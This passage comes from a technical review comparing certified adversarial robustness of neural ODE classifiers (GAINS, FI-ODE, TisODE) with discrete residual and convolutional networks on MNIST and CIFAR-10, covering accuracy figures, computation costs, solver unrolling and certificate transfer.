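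FI-ODE, the Lyapunov method, measures changes in the l2 norm, but its MNIST results can be compared with those of GAINS because every change with an l2 norm of at most 0.2 also changes each pixel by at most 0.2. The GAINS network with ε_t = 0.22 therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 79.7% at an l2 radius of 0.2, where FI-ODE reached 81.65% with a clean accuracy of 99.35%. For small l2 changes, FI-ODE loses far less clean accuracy for a similar guarantee. But the GAINS certificates also cover changes of 0.2 in every pixel at once, which have an l2 norm of 5.6, and FI-ODE has no certificates for changes that large.

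### CIFAR-10 at a very small radius

Zeqiri and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε_t = 0.001. It reached 60.8% clean accuracy, 57.6% adversarial accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy at ε = 0.001, again on 1,000 test images. They report no standard deviation, which suggests a single run.

They take this result as evidence that the method scales to CIFAR-10. It shows that the training and verification can run on colour images, but the radius is only about a quarter of one brightness level, so the region contains no 8-bit image except the original. The commonly used CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are about 8 and 31 times larger. Clean accuracy is also low for such an easy robustness requirement. Without a conventionally trained network of the same design for comparison, it is unclear how much of the low accuracy is due to certified training and how much to the small architecture.

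FI-ODE's certificates cover larger changes here as well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an l-infinity radius of 0.001 corresponds to an l2 norm of at most 0.055. FI-ODE certified 42.27% of the test images at an l2 radius of 0.141, which covers changes of up to 0.0025 per number, and its clean accuracy was 78.34%. GAINS certifies more images, but only for changes of up to 0.001 per number.

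### The comparison with TisODE

On MNIST, Zeqiri and colleagues compared their method directly with TisODE, the defence that penalizes movement after the end time. They used PGD to attack a trained model released by Yan and colleagues, on the same 1,000 test images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | Adversarial, ε = 0.15 | Adversarial, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TisODE | 99.3% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 55.5% |
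| GAINS, ε_t = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% |

At ε = 0.2, the GAINS network's adversarial accuracy is 29 points higher than TisODE's. GAINS is more robust at this radius regardless of the attack's quality, because its certified accuracy guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 79.7%, while TisODE's robust accuracy is at most 55.5%. The same argument works at ε = 0.15, where the bounds are 83.7% and 78.6%. At ε = 0.1, TisODE has the higher adversarial accuracy, but it has no certificates, so it remains unclear which network is more robust.

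The comparison is weak evidence about which architecture is better, because the two networks were trained very differently. Yan and colleagues trained TisODE on clean images and images with random noise, whereas the GAINS network was trained on bounds over regions with a radius of up to 0.22. Random noise rarely comes close to the worst change within a region. A plain neural ODE with adversarial training at ε_t = 0.11 reaches 59.4% at ε = 0.2, slightly more than TisODE. Separating the effects of training and architecture would require training TisODE adversarially at a radius of 0.22.

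TisODE has about three times as many parameters, so size does not explain the result. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain TisODE's figures, because Yan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps of length 0.1. They reported 67.4% accuracy for TisODE under PGD at ε = 0.2, well above the 55.5% in the new test. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but clean accuracy was above 99%, so this changes the figure by less than one point. The stronger attack in the new test probably accounts for most of the remaining gap, though differences between the trained models could also contribute.

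### Replications and later work

The repository by Zeqiri and colleagues contains trained image classifiers for all three random seeds, so others could recompute the certificates without retraining them. In July 2026 it had three commits and no formal releases.

The June 2026 paper on TNODEV was the most obvious place for a new comparison, but it does not include one. Sayed and colleagues list nine earlier tools and techniques for neural ODEs, but not GAINS or any extension of it. Their MNIST experiments used linear blocks, so they do not test the GAINS results either.

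Later work has applied related ideas mainly to control. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) trains neural network controllers to keep a system inside a polytope, a region with flat faces. It embeds the system in a larger one, where a single evaluation can certify that no trajectory leaves the polytope, so training needs no sampled paths. The method ran faster than earlier sampling-based approaches in its two experiments, but its bounds are still overly conservative. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes the reachability calculation differentiable, so dynamics models and controllers can be trained directly on its bounds.

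According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training for discrete image classifiers still rely on interval bound propagation. Many of their refinements change only the loss or the size of the propagated box, so they should also work on a solver's reference path. SABR is a natural candidate, since Müller, Fischer and Vechev of the GAINS team developed it with a colleague at about the same time as GAINS. Its smaller boxes would widen less in the Dormand–Prince steps, which might let the dynamics network contribute more to the classification.

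## Certified accuracy and cost against discrete residual networks

The GAINS paper has no discrete baseline. Zeqiri and colleagues compare several kinds of training and two kinds of solver, but only on networks with an ODE block. Huang and colleagues compare FI-ODE only with other ODE-based and equilibrium models, and Sayed and colleagues run two verifiers on the same classifiers in their MNIST experiment. Nobody appears to have since published a comparison in which a residual network and a neural ODE of equal size go through the same certified training and the same verifier. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from counting operations and from discrete networks that differ from GAINS in several respects.

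### Equal size, unequal work

The GAINS classifier for MNIST has 45,866 parameters: 832 and 25,632 in the encoder's two convolutional layers, 19,072 in the dynamics network and 330 in the output layer. A residual block with the same two 3 by 3 convolutions would have 18,496 parameters, 576 fewer than the dynamics network, because it would not receive the time t as a 33rd channel. Replacing the ODE block with this residual block would give a discrete network with 45,290 parameters, about 1% fewer than the GAINS classifier.

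The activations would have to match too. Zeqiri and colleagues put a ReLU after both convolutions of the dynamics network g, so its output is never negative and no component of the state can decrease in the exact solution. The closest discrete counterpart is a residual block that computes z + g(z), with the same final ReLU in g. Standard residual networks apply the last ReLU after the addition, so a block can decrease a component as well as increase it.

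On an MNIST image, the encoder and output layer need about 525,000 multiplications, and one evaluation of the dynamics network needs about 304,000. A residual block evaluates its network once, while a Dormand–Prince step needs six new evaluations because it reuses the last one from the previous step. The solver also needs one extra evaluation at the start. A rejected step also uses six evaluations but doesn't advance the time.

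The table shows the total for the whole classifier. The last column shows how much interval propagation widens a box in a separate example, a one-component block with g(z) = 0.5·z.

| Block | Evaluations of g | Multiplications per image | Widening of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual block | 1 | 0.82 million | 1.5 times |
| Two Euler steps of length 1/2 | 2 | 1.13 million | 1.56 times |
| One Dormand–Prince step of length 1 | 7 | 2.65 million | 6.7 times |
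| Four Dormand–Prince steps of length 1/4 | 25 | 8.13 million | 4.7 times |

With four Dormand–Prince steps, the classifier does about ten times as much work as the residual network. Its interval bounds are also much looser. They widen the box 4.7 times, while the exact solution widens it only 1.65 times. The difference comes from Dormand–Prince coefficients that interval arithmetic cannot cancel. Linear bounds would be exact in this example, but GAINS trains with intervals, so it has to push g closer to a constant than interval training of a residual block would.

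Discrete networks can also omit the residual connection. An ordinary convolutional layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, so a layer with a weight of 0.5 halves the width of the box. A residual block can't do this, because the widths of z and g(z) add up, as they do in an Euler step. The strongest discrete baseline at this size may therefore be a plain convolutional network.

The computation needed for verification depends on the size of the trajectory graph. Interval bounds roughly double the work of an ordinary pass in both kinds of network, so they don't affect the ratio between them. With seven evaluations per node, bounding the seven-node example graph would take about 19 times as much computation as bounding the residual network. A 282-node graph, roughly the limit for the MNIST settings, would take about 730 times as much. Linear bounds increase the difference further because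 the verifier substitutes back through the earlier calculations, and a single four-step path contains about 50 ReLU layers inside the block, compared with two in the residual block.

Training takes less computation than full verification because it samples only about four paths per image. If each path had four steps, training would still need up to about 100 bounded evaluations of g per image, while the residual block needs one.

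Neural ODEs are sometimes credited with saving memory in training, because a solver can run backwards and recompute earlier states instead of storing them. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* shows that deep residual networks can save memory in the same way, though its theory requires large depth and residual functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. GAINS does not use this saving when computing its bounds.

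### Discrete results in the l-infinity norm

Interval training of discrete networks had produced strong MNIST results before GAINS. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used interval bound propagation to reach certified accuracies of 97.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 92.0% at 0.3. SABR, which propagates smaller boxes, later improved on both. The table compares these results with those of GAINS.

| Classifier | Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
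|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.11 | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5% | 89.0% | Interval and linear bounds |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | Bounds and optimization solvers |
| SABR | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2% | 98.2% | Branch and bound |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.22 | MNIST, 0.2 | 91.8% | 79.7% | Interval and linear bounds |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 92.0% | Bounds and optimization solvers |
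| SABR | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 93.4% | Branch and bound |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 60.8% | 57.1% | Interval and linear bounds |
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 62.8% | Branch and bound |

The discrete and GAINS results in this table are poorly matched. The discrete networks are plain convolutional networks without residual blocks, and they are much larger than the GAINS networks. On CIFAR-10, the SABR network has about 17 million parameters, while the GAINS network has about 47,000, assuming that only the number of input channels changed from the MNIST version. The discrete results also cover the full test sets, while GAINS used the first 1,000 images. The smaller sample adds an error of about one percentage point, which is far too little to explain the gaps.

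The comparison favours GAINS because it is tested at smaller radii. A certificate at 0.3 also holds at 0.2, so the two discrete networks in the middle rows have certified accuracies of at least 92.0% and 93.4% at 0.2, where GAINS reaches 79.7%. On CIFAR-10, SABR certifies more images than GAINS even though its radius of 2/255 is about eight times as large as the 0.001 used for GAINS.

The verifiers also differ. Branch and bound starts from the same kind of bounds that GAINS uses. If these can't show whether an image is robust, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether the input to an unstable ReLU is negative or positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, and given enough time the method can determine whether any image is robust.

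The gap must come from the trained classifiers, however, because a better verifier could not close it. On MNIST at radius 0.1, PGD attacks reduce the GAINS network's accuracy to 91.5%. This is an upper limit on its certified accuracy, and it is more than six points below both discrete results. At radius 0.2, the limit is 84.5%. On CIFAR-10, even the GAINS network's clean accuracy of 60.8% is below SABR's certified accuracy.

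The network's small size probably accounts for part of it. The same architecture does better on MNIST with adversarial training, reaching 99.2% clean accuracy and 95.4% under PGD at radius 0.1. But a network may need more neurons to be accurate with narrow interval bounds than to be accurate under an attack.

The training recipe is another likely cause. Kaulen and colleagues list several refinements that the leading discrete methods share, including batch normalization, a special initialization and a regularizer suited to interval bounds. The GAINS classifier has no batch normalization. The ODE block could be a third cause, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

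### Tuning and the choice of trade-off

Even among discrete networks, the published figures depend heavily on tuning. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one configuration. Kaulen and colleagues argue for comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

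Of the two GAINS networks for MNIST, the one with ε_t = 0.11 has both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at radius 0.1, so the other is not on the Pareto front. At radius 0.2 both are on the front, because one has 95.5% clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy, while the other has 91.8% clean accuracy and 79.7% certified accuracy. Two networks give little information about the trade-offs available between them. Zeqiri and colleagues kept the final weight of the robust loss at 2/3 for image classification, and other weights might offer better trade-offs.

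CTBench, a 2025 benchmark for certified training, tuned all methods with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations to make the comparison between discrete networks fairer. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its systematic tuning and consistent implementation gave stronger guarantees than the original papers had reported. They criticize it for tuning towards a single trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy and greatly reduced clean accuracy on some datasets.

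Their own study from August 2026 searches for whole fronts with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings. These settings include the learning rate, schedule, training radius and loss weights. To save time, the study ranks configurations with a verifier that needs less compute than branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the fronts for SABR and MTL-IBP, which adds an interval loss to an adversarial loss, beat both the original results and those of CTBench. Discrete networks can therefore do better than SABR's 62.8% at this radius.

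Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that recent progress is smaller than it had seemed, especially at larger radii. No single method is best in every setting, but SABR tends to be best where clean accuracy has priority, and MTL-IBP gives stronger guarantees. These findings are a reason to start with plain interval training when comparing a neural ODE with a matched residual network, as long as both get the same tuning effort. Tuning the neural ODE would take far more computation, because each configuration requires bounds through many solver steps.

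### Discrete results in the l2 norm

On CIFAR-10 with l2 changes of up to 36/255, or 0.141, FI-ODE certifies 42.27% of the test images. The discrete Lipschitz-constrained network that Havens and colleagues used as a starting point in 2023 certifies 55.5%. Both classifiers' guarantees rest on the same principle, so this comparison is more informative than the one with GAINS, although the classifiers still differ in size and training.

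The discrete certificate is also much simpler. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, an image change of size ε can change the difference between two logits by at most √2·ε. An image is therefore certified at radius 0.141 if its correct logit exceeds all others by more than √2 · 0.141 ≈ 0.2. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network. FI-ODE needs the same margin of 0.2 in its rate of change, but has to check it over a whole decision boundary.

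Havens and colleagues also report a nearly matched comparison, though with equilibrium networks instead of neural ODEs. Converting their discrete network to an equilibrium network and fine-tuning it raised certified accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the same kind of equilibrium network did much worse when trained from scratch.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a small dense network for Fashion-MNIST, with 12 hidden layers and 1,664 neurons in total, that has 89.1% clean accuracy and 83.65% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.25. That radius allows a change of only about 0.009 in every pixel at once. GAINS certified 62.5% of its test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, which covers all l2 changes of up to 0.1. For l2 changes of that size, the dense network has the better guarantee by more than 20 points, but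 its certificates do not cover a change of 0.1 in every pixel at once.

The certifier is a formally verified program. Its result was within 0.05 percentage points of that from an unverified implementation, so the additional assurance sacrificed almost no certificates. GAINS has no comparable protection against rounding or programming errors. However, the verified certifier accepts only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, so it could not process a GAINS classifier.

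### Unrolling a fixed-step solver

A neural ODE with fixed steps is already a discrete network. Two Euler steps of length 1/2, for example, compute

z₁ = z₀ + ½·g(z₀, 0) and z₂ = z₁ + ½·g(z₁, ½).

These are two residual blocks that share their weights. At each step, the time input has the same value for every image, so its channel only adds a fixed offset to each of the two convolutions in g. These offsets differ between the two blocks. Writing the solver out this way is called unrolling. Zeqiri and colleagues note in their discussion of related work that unrolling turns fixed-step neural ODEs into conventional feed-forward networks.

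Higher-order solvers also unroll into networks, which *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) describes as multi-step residual networks. In a Dormand–Prince step, each evaluation of g receives a weighted sum of the state and the earlier evaluations, so the unrolled network has extra connections between its layers. Linear bound propagation for general computational graphs can handle these connections. The verifier needs neither a trajectory graph nor CURLS, because all images follow the same path. It can add branch and bound for the images that remain undecided.

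Unrolled networks also stay close to the differential equation if the steps are short. For residual networks with separate weights in each layer, the weights must also vary smoothly with depth, a condition that shared weights meet automatically. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) bounds the difference between a shared-weight network and its neural ODE, both for the states and for their first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, on which training depends.

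GAINS uses fixed steps in two places. The warm-up phase of image training uses the two Euler steps above. The forecasting model for the PhysioNet medical records has a second ODE block in its encoder, which Zeqiri and colleagues solve with single Euler steps, so the block always has only one path.

The missing baseline would therefore take little new code. One could continue the Euler phase to the full training radius and certify the result with an ordinary verifier. A third network, with the plain residual block in place of the ODE block, would separate the effect of repeated shared layers from that of adaptive steps. Three runs per network would be too few, because certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points at radius 0.1. With that much variation, measuring a difference between two networks with a standard error of one point would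 take about 15 runs of each.

A quicker test, which needs no training, is to take the path that most images follow in each released GAINS network and use those steps for every image. If an image's trajectory graph contains this path, the interval bounds along it cannot be wider than those from the full graph. The fixed-step version might therefore certify more images than the adaptive one. It could also lose some, because the final states differ slightly and the predicted label may change for a few images near a decision boundary.

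### What adaptive steps give in return

Adaptive steps are useful when the exact solution matters and its difficulty varies. The solver can take long steps where the state changes smoothly and short ones elsewhere, with the same error tolerance for both. In forecasting, the end time is the moment for which the model predicts a value. The PhysioNet series span up to 48 hours with irregular measurements, so a single fixed number of steps would suit some of them poorly.

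In image classification, the end time T = 1 has no such meaning. The label depends on the logits, and training can adapt the weights to whatever calculation produces them. Zeqiri and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the usual adaptive solver and their solver with controlled step sizes, but they did not test a fixed-step solver at full training radius. There is no evidence that the step-size control improves clean or certified accuracy on images.

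Interval training also removes much of the need for adaptive steps because it favours dynamics that vary little across each region. If g were constant in time and across states, a single Euler step would give the exact solution. Certified training moves the network towards this case. It is unknown how far the trained GAINS networks have moved, but counting their solver steps would be an easy first check.

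One drawback of adaptive steps is that they make running time unpredictable. In the *AntiNODE* study, Haque and colleagues made adaptive solvers do much more work by altering their inputs. This attack doesn't work on a residual network or an unrolled solver, because each performs the same operations for every image.

### Carrying a certificate across

Another option is to keep the neural ODE and do the proof on a discrete network. Sayed and colleagues (2025) used the formula ½·g′(z)·g(z) to derive a formal bound on the difference between a neural ODE and the residual block that one Euler step produces. If every component of g′(z)·g(z) stays between −b and b for all states that trajectories from the input region visit, the two outputs differ by at most b/2 in each component. Enlarging the reachable set of one model by b/2 in each direction therefore gives a set that contains all outputs of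 the other.

Certifying a label with this bound requires carrying it through the output layer. Let b = 0.2, so that each component differs by at most 0.1. If the absolute differences between the output weights for the correct class and a rival sum to 4, the lead of the correct class differs by at most 0.4 between the two models. A verifier that proves a lead of 0.5 for the residual network therefore also proves a lead of 0.1 for the neural ODE. A lead of 0.3 would certify the residual network but not the neural ODE.

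More steps reduce this loss. With N Euler steps of equal length, a standard estimate for the difference in each component is

(b/(2N)) · (e^L − 1)/L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, measured by the largest change in any component. For b = 0.2, L = 0.5 and N = 10, this is about 0.013, and the lead changes by at most 0.052. The unrolled network has ten blocks instead of one, so bounding it costs more and the bounds may be looser.

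Sayed and colleagues point out that the approach lets users apply any existing tool for discrete networks. The difficulty is finding b, which requires an enclosure of all states that the trajectories visit between times 0 and 1, a kind of calculation that has failed on large nonlinear blocks. A crude enclosure could suffice if g is small, since the states then cannot move far. Because the GAINS dynamics also depend on time, their bound would need an additional term for the rate at which g changes with t.

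The transferred certificate covers the exact solution of the ODE. If the deployed classifier uses an adaptive solver, its classification margin can differ from that of the exact solution, so the proof needs a second allowance for the solver's error. Deploying the discrete network that the verifier has already certified needs neither allowance.

### Reported running times

Zeqiri and colleagues ran each experiment on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card but do not report the certification time per image. The instructions for their code do not give running times either, but they include the commands for certifying 1,000 images with the trained networks, so anyone with a similar card could measure the time. Without published times, the operation counts above are the best available guide to how much computation GAINS needs, though they leave out the linear bounds.

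Reported times for other neural ODE verifiers range from under a second to almost half an hour per image. These tools prove different properties of different networks, so their times cannot be used to rank them.

Verifying a discrete network can take almost no computation, as with Lipschitz certificates, or be very slow, as with branch and bound, which produced the SABR results. Kaulen and colleagues found that branch and bound took too much computation to run on every configuration in their search, and they note that difficult cases often remain unsolved within a reasonable time. Users of discrete networks can try the fastest bound first on each image and move to slower methods only if the proof fails. With an adaptive neural ODE, even the fastest sound bound has to cover every path in the trajectory graph.
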